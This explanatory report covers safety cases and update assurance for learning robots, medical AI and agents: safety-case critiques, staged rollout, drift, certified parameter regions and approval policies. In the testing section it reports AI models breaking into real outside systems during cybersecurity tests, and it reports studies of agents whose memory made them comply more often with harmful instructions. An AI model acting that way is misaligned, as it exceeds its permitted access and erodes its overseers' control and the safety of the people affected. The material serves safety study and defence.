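A safety case explains why the robot is safe, which test results alone don't do. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims, until a test, calculation or inspection can support each one. It also sets out the conditions on which the argument depends. A defeater is a doubt that would undermine any part of the argument.

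Suppose the manufacturer claims that the robot, driving at up to 1 m/s in this warehouse, will fail to stop for a person less than once in a million hours. The manufacturer argues that this could happen in three ways: the scanner might not detect the person, the robot might brake too late, or part of the stopping system might be broken.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone in the robot's path | 3,000 trials with dummies, without a miss | The trials may be too few |
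| The robot stops in time | A calculation that it needs 1.36 m, and brake tests on a clean floor | Oil could halve the braking |
| The stop works when needed | Failure rates that add up to 6 × 10⁻⁷ an hour | A software update could delay the stop command |

The first doubt is enough to reject the claim as it stands. Even after 3,000 trials without a miss, the scanner might still miss one person in 1,000. At 2.5 approaches an hour, that could be one missed person every 400 hours, whereas the claim was about a million hours. The manufacturer has to find stronger evidence, perhaps from the physics of the scanner, or make a weaker claim.

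Engineers can answer the doubt about oil by lowering the robot's top speed. On oil, with half its braking strength, a robot moving at 1 m/s needs 2.41 m to stop for someone walking towards it, but at 0.5 m/s it needs only 1.19 m. Somebody might also step out from behind a shelf 0.9 m away. The slower robot would stop in time on a dry floor, where it needs 0.72 m, but not on an oily one. Each doubt can be answered separately, but the claim still fails if someone steps out when the floor is oily, so the robot would have to slow down further at corners. At 0.25 m/s it needs 0.67 m on oil.

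The manufacturer might instead dismiss the doubt about oil because the warehouse stores only paper. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that engineers record the reason for including or dismissing each doubt, the assumption behind it and the harm it could lead to. If the warehouse later started storing cooking oil, a reviewer could use this record to see which part of the argument no longer held.

### AMLAS: a safety case for a learned model

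*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a learned component. Its six stages cover the component's role in the system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has a template for the argument, which developers fill in with their own evidence.

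The worked example is a car's camera model that has to detect stop signs. The model must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections to under 1% per frame and errors in a sign's position to 1.2 metres. The developers then translate these requirements into a score they can measure on images, and have to show that a model with a good enough score would also meet the original requirements.

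A 95% detection rate can mean different things depending on how testers count the frames. A car moving at 15 m/s with a camera that takes 30 frames a second would record about 160 frames of each sign. A model that detected each sign in 95% of its frames would miss about eight and still detect the sign in plenty of time. But if testers pooled the frames from all the signs, a model that missed one sign in twenty completely could also reach 95%, and the car might drive straight through that junction. An assessor would have to ask whether the 95% applied to each sign or to the pooled frames.

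The model must also work across set ranges of rain, fog, glare, general lighting, objects in front of the sign and damage to it. The example's categories allow 1,728 combinations. Paterson and colleagues don't expect complete coverage, so they add images of combinations that experts know are difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. People who did not develop the model should choose these images to try to make it fail.

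At deployment, the developers in the example discover that the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the model's parameters less precisely. They have to repeat the tests on that computer, because the earlier results came from a slightly different model.

AMLAS mainly suits models that developers train on labelled examples before release. The warehouse robot's grasping model learns by trial and reward, which makes the stages harder to separate. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to such models, using a simple delivery vehicle as its example. It points out that the reward, which developers choose in the training stage, affects which situations the model explores and therefore what data it learns from. Checking the data first and the training afterwards may not work for this robot.

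### UL 4600 and the UN rules for driverless vehicles

UL 4600 is an American standard for judging the safety cases of driverless vehicles and other products that work without human supervision. Its third edition added lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard doesn't prescribe any technology and requires both a self-assessment and an independent assessment.

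"Independent" has a narrow meaning here. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, a 2021 document by a principal contributor to the standard, explains that the assessor may come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The development team does the deeper technical assessment. The developer doesn't have to show the safety case to the public or to any other company.

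The new United Nations rules for automated driving give public authorities a larger role. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved them in June 2026. The rules consist of two texts with largely the same technical content. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and the other is a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt in their own law.

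The regulation is not in force yet but could take effect at the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system covering the vehicle's whole life, submit a safety case, show that their simulations are credible, record safety data and monitor their vehicles after release. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, explains that the safety case must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This standard is stricter than Waymo's comparison, which includes drunk and distracted drivers.

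The template sets no numerical limits, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), another law firm's analysis. It requires, for instance, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but doesn't specify how many miles or trials would demonstrate this. A fixed test would be easier to apply, but manufacturers could train their cars to pass it, and no fixed test would suit both a motorway lorry and a city taxi. Without a fixed test, however, two authorities could judge the same evidence differently. Since countries that apply the binding regulation recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer might take a weak safety case to the most lenient authority.

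### The case against safety cases

In 2006, Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called the aircraft's safety case "riddled with errors", according to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). It had missed the main dangers, and he judged it virtually worthless as a safety tool. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* adds that he identified the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, because the paperwork had come at the expense of real safety.

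The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT. One of her main objections is confirmation bias. People who set out to show a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to read unclear evidence in its favour. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the same concern about AI developers who write safety cases for their own systems. A robot maker with 500 orders waiting would have a reason to accept the 3,000 clean scanner trials without looking further.

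Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, reject some of the criticism, such as the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. But they accept that confirmation bias is a credible problem.

The usual remedy is to search for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method the search can become superficial and biased, and that unstated assumptions are especially easy to overlook. For example, a writer who has never considered that the floor could be wet won't state in the safety case that it is assumed to be dry. A second reader may not notice the omission either. *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, argues that reviewers have the same bias as the people who write the cases, and that prescriptive rules based on past accidents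 are preferable.

Such rules work well for hazards that have caused accidents before. Engineers don't need a new argument for how far a guard should be from a blade, for example. But robots that learn their own routes have had few accidents for rule writers to study, and a rule based on older robots could miss what is new about them. A reasonable compromise is to use fixed rules for the parts that engineers understand well, such as brakes and emergency stops, and a safety case for the rest.

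Assessors' dependence on developers is easier to fix than bias. An assessor who is on the manufacturer's payroll, or who hopes to assess its next robot, risks losing work by rejecting this one. A public authority or an insurer could choose the assessor instead, and the manufacturer could still pay. It would also help to count how many of the engineers' recorded doubts led to a change in the robot. If they recorded sixty doubts and dismissed them all, they were probably defending the design rather than examining it.

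### Testing, release and monitoring

Testing can itself be dangerous. The Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe was on a test drive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models internet access. Anthropic also criticised the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real.

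A robot maker could make a similar mistake. To see what the learned controller does without its safety filter, engineers might send its commands to a simulated robot. If someone has left the wrong setting on, the real robot in the next room will move too. Unplugging the real robot's motors prevents this, whatever the settings are. A test that removes a safeguard to study a failure needs more protection than ordinary use does.

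An AI system can be released in stages. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. According to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026), a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

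If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 with no serious error, it could be up to 0.6%. Such rates would be unacceptable for a powerful heart drug, but the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. The pilot's safety therefore depends on the short list as much as on the physicians.

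In the first stage, the physician can prevent an error, but in the second, the patient may already have used the treatment by the time the physician finds it. The weekly sample detects mainly frequent errors. If physicians checked 5% of prescriptions and one in 1,000 contained a serious error, they would find one such error for every 20,000 prescriptions, on average. A robot maker could release its fleet in similar stages, starting with a few robots in an aisle closed to staff, but it should move to the next stage because the results are good, not just because enough time has passed.

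Once a product is in use, monitoring often depends on people reporting accidents. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by Babic and colleagues of the US database of medical-device incidents. The review covered 943 adverse events across 823 AI devices from 2010 to 2023, and found the reporting system "insufficient" for assessing the devices' safety and effectiveness. One reason is that a gradual decline in performance doesn't count as an adverse event, so nobody has to report it.

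Suppose a program that reads scans used to detect 95% of tumours and now detects 90%. In a hospital that scans 1,000 patients with tumours a year, it misses 50 more than before. Doctors already expected some misses, so no single case shows that the program has got worse. To detect the decline, the hospital has to calculate the detection rate regularly, which means finding out later which patients had tumours.

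The warehouse has the same problem if it records only collisions. A robot's stopping distance may grow a little every month without appearing in the records until the robot hits someone. Measuring that distance with a dummy once a month would reveal the trend at very little cost.

Monitoring can also show that the original requirements were incomplete. Paterson and colleagues mention an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer that could correctly classify a tissue sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased area. The designers had not identified this hazard, and a monitor that checked only whether each diagnosis was right would have counted such a case as a success.

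### Which errors can be reversed

In its 2019 paper, the Commission asked developers to make errors reversible where possible. Software engineers are used to this, because they can often reinstall the previous version of a program within minutes. A rollback would restore the warehouse robot's parameters, speed limits and route maps, but it wouldn't heal a crushed hand or retrieve camera footage that an intruder had copied.

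Some errors fall between these extremes because people can reverse them only for a limited time. If the robot puts a box on the wrong pallet, a worker can move it until the lorry leaves. Designers can lengthen that time. The robot could leave boxes in a holding area for an hour, and an office agent could move files to a recycle bin instead of deleting them, or hold large payments until the next day. Where a delay is impossible, designers can make the error less severe, for example by limiting an injury to a bruise, from which people usually recover. Physical systems can therefore meet the demand in part, mainly through their original design and much less through rollback.

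Even for software, a rollback works only if the old version is safe in present conditions and still fits the hardware, which it may not if the robots have new grippers. The manufacturer must also remove whatever data caused the fault, or the next round of training may bring the fault back.

Afdideh and colleagues show how the last condition can fail. Their system, AEGIS, decides whether a retrained medical model is fit for release and separately raises an alarm if the model already in use is at risk. In one test, they deliberately corrupted a large batch of hospital data. The retrained model then detected only 42.8% of sepsis cases, so AEGIS rejected it, but the existing model also failed on the same batch. A hospital would then have no safe version to install and would need doctors who could work without the software. A warehouse would similarly need to stop its robots and have people fetch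 the boxes.

A rollback also comes too late for anyone hurt before somebody notices the fault. Together, the 500 robots meet people about 10,000 times a day. If a bad update causes an injury in one meeting in 10,000, and the manufacturer takes three days to discover this, about three people will be injured before the rollback. If only five robots receive the update, they will meet people about 300 times in those three days, and there is a 97% chance that they will injure nobody. But the manufacturer would then see no sign of the fault and may send the update to the other 495.

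Running updated robots at a quarter of their normal speed for the first few weeks would make any impact much weaker. The manufacturer could then update more robots at once and learn from errors that people are more likely to recover from. It would still have to show that robots that behave well at 0.25 m/s also behave well at 1 m/s.

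## Learning after deployment: how evidence lapses and how to keep it valid

Running updated robots slowly for a few weeks works if they stay the same during those weeks. But the warehouse robot's grasping model keeps adjusting its parameters as boxes slip. How much of the manufacturer's evidence remains valid depends on what changes in the robot and how often.

### Four ways a product can change

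A locked model keeps the parameters it had at release. *Position* (2026) argues against this practice but reports that it is typical of deployed reinforcement learning systems, which developers train in simulation or on demonstrations and then freeze. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots with learned controllers on a live electric-motor production line in Pohang, South Korea. Each task needed less than 20 minutes of real-world data, and the robots worked near people without fences. As long as nobody retrains those controllers, test results from their first day still describe them a year later.

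Periodic retraining replaces the model at chosen moments. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot used reinforcement learning on a pilot production line with the electronics manufacturer Longcheer, according to The Robot Report. Ubergizmo (2025) reported that the robot retrains only when the product or its surroundings change, which leaves time to check each version. People can also check the training data. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a team trained a packaging robot on site in rounds over about two weeks. The team reviewed every recorded attempt by hand, including 1,401 in the third round, and removed the faulty ones. By comparison, the 500 warehouse robots, at 1,000 grasps each, would record half a million attempts a day.

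In continuous learning, the model changes while the product is in use. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, connected 16 two-armed robots to a shared model and gave them eight tasks, from restocking groceries to brewing tea. The system updated the model from the robots' successes and failures and regularly sent them the new version. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of practice. The reward was 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, so a robot that bumped someone's hand while completing a task would have received the same reward as one that didn't.

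An agent can also learn without changing any parameters, by storing notes about past tasks and reading the relevant ones before each new task. Its output is *y* = *f*(*x*, *m*, θ), where *m* is the notes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added such a memory to seven locked language models, including the commercial models GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, using two experimental systems to store and retrieve the notes. The behaviour of all seven models changed as the notes accumulated. A buyer told that a robot's model is locked should therefore also ask whether the robot has a memory.

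### Why the evidence lapses

When learning changes the robot, earlier tests and proofs, like earlier operating hours, remain evidence about the new version only if something connects the two versions. This could be a proof that learning cannot affect the stop or a measurement showing that both versions respond alike.

All machines change with use, but a change doesn't always invalidate earlier tests. Brake tests remain valid after a week of wear on the pads because the effect on stopping distance is gradual and engineers know how to predict it. They have no comparable rule for the parameters of a neural network, where a small adjustment can change some answers completely and leave others alone.

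Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, show that keeping a model's parameters close to their old values can do little to preserve its performance. Many developers shrink a language model by rounding each parameter to one of sixteen values. Liu and colleagues add new facts by moving each parameter only within the interval that rounds to the same stored value, so anyone can recover the released file exactly. In one test, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, still fell by 8.2 points after the first round of new material. They describe the loss of certification, rather than computing time, as the main drawback of updating a released model, and they don't claim that the original model's validation carries over to the updated one.

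The evidence remains valid for any part of the system that learning cannot change, such as a fixed safety filter around a learning controller. For every other part, the manufacturer has to either limit how much learning can change it or collect new evidence.

### A locked model ages too

Freezing the parameters would avoid the problem only if the warehouse also stayed the same. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in the correct outputs for them. Suppose the robot's locked camera model misses one in 1,000 people in ordinary clothes and one in 50 in heavy winter coats. In September, when 10% of the staff wear coats, it misses about three people in 1,000. In January, when half of them do, it misses more than ten in 1,000, even though its parameters haven't changed.

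Medical software has the same problem. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) notes that a locked model can get worse as doctors change how they treat patients or as a hospital's patients change. The software can also cause drift, because clinicians change their decisions as they come to trust or distrust it. Similarly, staff who have seen the robot stop many times may start stepping out closer in front of it.

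Locking the model therefore makes drift easier to diagnose, though it doesn't prevent it. If a robot with a locked model starts missing people more often, the cause must be a change in the warehouse or the hardware. If the robot has been learning, the cause could also be a change in the model.

*Position* argues that deployed systems should keep learning, because many of them continue to receive feedback. For example, a recommendation system records what people watch, and a coding assistant records which suggestions programmers accept. The argument is strongest where the feedback measures what matters. The warehouse robot learns within seconds whether it has dropped a box, but it gets almost no feedback about people it failed to detect, because most of them walk past unharmed.

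### How far a narrow update reaches

To handle winter coats, the manufacturer could train the model on more pictures of people wearing them. It would expect this narrow update to change little else. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) tested this expectation on language models. They gave two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, small updates on medical questions, on legal questions, and on a rule for filing science and technology news under business. They then compared each updated model with its predecessor on nearly 12,000 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains.

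| Model and update | Decisions changed inside the intended subject | Decisions changed outside it | Share of all changes that fell inside | Net change in accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 22.1% | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 points |
| Qwen, legal | 24.2% | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 points |
| Qwen, news filing | 23.7% | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 points |
| Llama, medical | 23.8% | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 points |
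| Llama, legal | 35.9% | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 points |
| Llama, news filing | 25.4% | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 points |

Across all updates of these kinds, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the intended subject. This is partly because there were more than four times as many non-medical questions as medical ones, so even a lower rate of change among them produced more changes in total. Random variation explains few of the changes. When Usama and Qadir reran the old models with the questions grouped differently, fewer than 1% of the answers changed.

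For the medical and legal updates, overall accuracy hid most of the changes to individual answers. Of every 1,000 non-medical questions, the Qwen medical update turned about 44 wrong answers into right ones and 33 right answers into wrong ones. It also replaced 22 wrong answers with different wrong ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see a gain of about 11 right answers but not the 33 new errors, which could affect users who had relied on the earlier answers.

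The news-filing update did visible damage because the model learned a shortcut. Science and technology had always been option D and business option C, so the model partly learned to answer C. When Usama and Qadir shuffled the options during training, the changes outside the subject fell from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen, which was still about eleven times the random variation.

The changes were concentrated where the old model had been unsure. The medical and legal updates changed 50% to 60% of the decisions on which it had been almost undecided between two answers, but 0.4% or less of those on which it had been very confident. These percentages may not carry over to a robot's camera model, but such a model also uses the same parameters for every image. Its undecided cases would probably include a crouching worker in a dark jacket, so training it on winter coats could change the decisions that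 matter most.

### Agents that become less safe through experience

Zhao and colleagues found a similar side effect in agents whose parameters never changed. The agents first built up notes from harmless tasks, such as finding information on websites or doing household chores in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues then measured how often the agents complied with harmful instructions. On the household tasks, compliance rose from 30.1% to 39.0% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. All seven models got worse on all three sets of tests.

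The notes made every prompt longer, and long prompts can confuse a model. To test whether length was the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. Compliance stayed close to its original level, so the content of the notes was responsible. They described how to get things done, such as how to light something or where to put it, but not when to refuse. Agents became less safe as they read more notes before a task.

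When the agents also stored examples of refusing, they complied with fewer harmful instructions but refused more harmless ones. In tests where the memory grew during use, compliance with harmful instructions rose early and never returned to its starting level.

A language model graded the responses, and the tested models are no longer the most capable, so current agents may do better. But the problem isn't limited to weak models, because a collection of successes contains few lessons about when to stop. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), models that never acted unsafely when tested without memory did so once they had memory, and particular incidents in an agent's past could trigger the change.

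A manufacturer therefore needs to test an agent with a full memory as well as an empty one, and keep a record of what each agent's memory contains. One advantage of memory over retraining is that deleting the notes restores the tested agent, because its parameters never changed.

### A certified region of parameters

Verifying a model after every adjustment is impractical if it adjusts itself daily. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, instead verify in advance all the parameter values that learning may reach. They look for a connected region *T* that contains the current parameters and satisfies

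E[φ(θ, *x*, *y*)] ≤ δ for every θ in *T*.

Here *x* is an input from the original task and *y* is the right answer to it. If the penalty φ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, its average E is the error rate, and δ is the highest error rate the manufacturer will accept. If training produces parameters outside *T*, software projects them back to the nearest point in *T*. The guarantee on the original task then holds regardless of the new data or training method.

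For example, suppose a detector with two parameters computes a score θ₁*x*₁ + θ₂*x*₂, and the robot stops if the score is at least 3. The parameters are (2, 1), and an image of a person has the values (1, 2), so the score is 4. If θ₁ stays between 1.5 and 2.5 and θ₂ between 0.75 and 1.25, the lowest possible score for this image is 1.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2 = 3. The robot therefore stops for the person in the image with any parameters in these ranges.

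Suppose that training on new boxes proposes the parameters (0.5, 1.1). The score would be 2.7, and the robot wouldn't stop. The software moves θ₁ back to 1.5, which raises the score to 3.7. The method can also reject harmless updates, such as (1.2, 1.1). That update would give a safe score of 3.4, but the software would still move it because it lies outside the parameter box.

For a neural network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use interval bounds, the simplest method for proving properties of networks. They hold each test input fixed, let the parameters vary within a box, and enlarge the box as far as they can while the worst-case error stays within the limit. They also subtract a safety margin from the limit because the test inputs are only a sample. With 10,000 test images and 95% confidence, this margin is about 1.2 percentage points, so to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, the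 worst-case error on the sample must be at most about 3.8%.

Tests of the method used networks that learned several tasks in sequence. A small network learned pairs of handwritten digits, with accuracy competitive with standard methods for preventing forgetting, which offer no guarantee. Tests on larger networks updated only the last part. For colour photographs, most of an 18-layer network stayed fixed after the first task. For detecting hate speech, the training changed only a single layer that worked on the fixed outputs of large language models.

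They updated only the last part because interval bounds get looser with every layer, so a small change near the input could appear to have an enormous effect on the output. The box then allows almost no change to the early layers. A robot's camera model has many layers, and learning to recognise something new may require changing the early ones.

A guarantee is also of little use if the model can no longer learn. In one experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task averaged 20% inside an ordinary region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues raised it to 73% by using a few examples of the new task, available in advance, to choose which parameters to leave free. The method therefore suits a manufacturer that can foresee what its robots will need to learn. A change plan approved in advance requires the same foresight.

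The guarantee covers average accuracy. If 3% of the test images show crouching workers, a model could miss every one of them and still be 95% accurate. The manufacturer can calculate a separate region for crouching workers and keep the parameters where the two regions overlap, though each extra requirement limits how much the model can change as it learns. The guarantee also holds if an attacker has poisoned the new data, but only for the original kinds of input, so the attacker could still teach the model to ignore anyone who holds up a particular sign.

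### A declared region of permitted change

Usama and Qadir place the limit on behaviour instead of parameters. Before training, the developer declares a region *E* of inputs on which the new model may behave differently, such as images of people in winter coats. The developer also publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so nobody can redraw the region afterwards to fit the result. After training, the quantity to check is the leakage:

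λ = *P*(*f*₁(*x*) ≠ *f*₀(*x*), given that *x* is outside *E*)

An update can change a model's decisions on inputs that the update was not supposed to affect. To estimate the probability of this, the developer runs the old model *f*₀ and the new model *f*₁ on the same fresh inputs of that kind and counts how often they disagree. The inputs don't need labels, because the developer doesn't need to know which model is right.

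The manufacturer can certify with 95% confidence that the leakage is at most 5% if 59 answers in a row are unchanged, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. This is the same calculation as for failures of the robot's stop. The manufacturer must fix the number of answers beforehand, because if it keeps adding answers and checking until the result looks good, it will sometimes succeed by luck. In a simulation by Usama and Qadir, repeating a standard calculation after every five answers wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, rather than the intended 5%.

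They therefore use a test that the developer may stop at any time. If no answer has changed, it certifies a limit ε, with a chance of error of at most α, as soon as

(*n* + 1)(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α

With both ε and α at 5%, the left side is 0.0503 after 157 answers and 0.0481 after 158, so the test needs 158 unchanged answers.

A betting analogy explains the extra answers. A gambler starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the leakage is above 5%. If the claim is true, the bets are no better than fair, so the gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching €20. The developer can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence once the gambler reaches €20, however many answers that takes. A gambler who stakes everything on "no change" gets there after 59 unchanged answers, but loses all the money at the first changed one. The 158-answer test spreads the stake over every possible leakage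 rate, so it can still succeed after some changed answers. If the developer declares the limit in advance, another way of spreading the stake needs at most 72 unchanged answers.

Real updates change some answers, and none of the ordinary medical, legal or news-filing updates passed at 5%. Usama and Qadir got most of them to pass by adding a training penalty that grows as the new model departs from the old one on everyday unlabelled questions. With the strongest penalty, leakage fell from 9.9% to 1.4% for Qwen's medical update and from 21.8% to 1.1% for its news-filing update. Six updates trained with the penalty passed at 5% after 200 to 1,750 answers. The news filing worked as well as before, but Qwen lost part of its small gain on medical questions.

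Changes can add up over several updates, so Usama and Qadir applied four in a row: medical, legal, news filing and a set of edited facts. The table compares the final models with the originals on questions outside all four declared regions.

| Model | Decisions changed, ordinary training | Decisions changed, with the penalty | Certified limit from adding up the four updates | Certified limit from comparing first and last directly |
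|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 19.0% | 4.3% | 12.0% | 5.2% |
| Llama | 41.1% | 5.8% | 17.6% | 6.8% |

Adding up the limits never understates the total change, but it can overstate it, because some updates change the same answers or reverse earlier changes. After twenty updates with a limit of 5% each, the total would reach 100% and guarantee nothing. A developer who keeps the original model can avoid this by comparing the newest version with it directly.

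The method failed on open-ended chat. When Usama and Qadir reran the unchanged models with the prompts grouped differently, 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's changed in substance. No update could be certified at 5% or even 10%, because more than 10% of replies changed without any update. The method therefore suits a robot that chooses between "stop" and "go" much better than an office agent that writes emails. For a model that sets a speed, engineers would first have to define what counts as a different decision, such as a difference of more than 0.05 m/s.

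Even for the stop, a limit of 5% is far too loose. To match performance level *d* with this test alone, the manufacturer would need about 7.5 million approaches without a changed decision, which would take the whole fleet eighteen months to collect. The test is more useful for finding unexpected side effects within a day. Even then, a low overall rate can hide many changes in a small group. One update that Usama and Qadir trained with the penalty changed about 5% of Qwen's decisions overall, but at least 89% of its decisions on questions closely related to the edited facts. The manufacturer should therefore test crouching workers, children and other important groups separately.

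### An error budget for repeated approvals

Manufacturers often update a model to improve it, so they may not want to keep the new version close to the old one. They can instead allow any change and use labelled data to check whether the new version is good enough. This check works for a single update but can fail over a series of them.

If a test allows each new version to be up to one percentage point less accurate than the last, ten updates could lower accuracy by ten points even though every one of them passed. Drug researchers call this bio-creep, and it can happen when they test each new drug only against the one before it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents that modify themselves. If an agent lost 1% of its compliance with safety rules in every generation, it would lose about 40% over 50 generations, and no single loss would be large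 enough to set off an alarm.

A second problem is that repeated submissions make it more likely that a bad update will pass by chance. If a test wrongly passes a bad update 5% of the time and a manufacturer submits twenty bad updates, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even an honest team that keeps trying ideas will eventually get a lucky result.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated both problems for software that diagnoses a disease. They measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new version was acceptable if it was better on one measure and at most five points worse on the other. The simulated developer made each proposal 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25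 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. Every proposal was acceptable when compared with the last approved version, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

| Approval policy | Versions approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
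| Compare with the first version | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Compare with every approved version, within an error budget | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each proposal with the first version worked well here, but it doesn't protect later improvements. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The policy of comparing only with the first version kept approving changes that made the software worse, because they were still better than the weak original.

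The error budget limits bad approvals that happen by chance. Feng and colleagues allowed an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of fifteen periods. Each new test uses part of this budget, which becomes available again once the test leaves the window. If a manufacturer divided this budget equally among twenty tests, each could have a 1% chance of wrongly passing a bad update. The probability of at least one bad approval would then be about 18% instead of 64%.

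Stricter tests need more data and delay good updates. In a simulation where every proposed update was a large improvement, sensitivity averaged 75% over the whole period with the error budget and 79% when the policy approved everything. A locked model averaged 68%, so updating cautiously was still better than not updating at all. Feng and colleagues couldn't extend the guarantee indefinitely without severely slowing approvals. They suggest that human experts could do a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle the updates in between.

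### What each remedy assumes about drift

None of these guarantees automatically holds after the warehouse changes. A certified region of parameters limits errors on the kinds of input that were common when the manufacturer calculated it. A region calculated from September's images gives little assurance about errors in January, when half the staff wear coats. The manufacturer can calculate a new region from January's images only if the current model performs well enough on them. Otherwise, no region around the model's parameters can meet the error limit, and the manufacturer has to retrain the model first.

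The test for leakage assumes that the sampled inputs resemble those the model will meet later. Usama and Qadir show that limited drift in the inputs loosens the guarantee by a known factor. If no kind of input becomes more than three times as common, the share of all decisions that change outside the declared region can at most triple. They didn't test this on real traffic over time. The comparison with the old model also becomes less useful as that model ages, because a new version that agrees with it will repeat its mistakes about winter coats.

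Feng and colleagues assume for their error budget that the patient population stays the same. Their simulations suggest that the budget still works if drift affects all versions alike, because a worse version remains worse. But when drift repeatedly changed which version was better, the policy approved versions that were good only briefly. By the end of that simulation, sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a locked model that was never updated.

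Feng later developed a policy that allows for drift, as long as no version's performance can change by more than a set amount from one period to the next. It needs a fresh labelled sample in every period, and it lets the software abstain, at a fixed cost, when no version seems good enough. Suppose a wrong decision about how to grip a box costs €1, calling a member of staff costs €0.10, and the policy has a margin of €0.02. The average cost per decision then stays at or below €0.12, however poor the proposed updates are. This would suit the grasping model, because the damage from a dropped box can be measured in money and a person can pick the box up, but not the stop, because the average cost could stay low even if the robot crushed someone's hand.

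## Legal rules for products that change after approval

Feng's policy could help a manufacturer decide whether to install an update, but the law determines whether it may do so without approval. Lawmakers wrote most product-safety rules for products that stay the same. US regulators, for example, evaluate a medical device at one point in time and expect it to remain largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). For products that learn, lawmakers have tried forbidding dangerous changes, approving some changes in advance, and requiring a new assessment after a change.

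### Forbidding dangerous changes

The European Union's Machinery Regulation allows a robot to learn but limits how it may change. Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the robot is learning. The robot must stay within its defined task and movement space and remain correctable at all times. If software performs a safety function, the robot must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year.

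Suppose the manufacturer limits the warehouse robot's arm to 0.25 m/s near people. The robot can be allowed to learn to grip wet cardboard more gently, but it must not learn to exceed the limit to fetch more boxes. The manufacturer can ensure this by storing the limit in a controller that the learning software cannot write to, and a checker can confirm it by trying to change the limit from that software.

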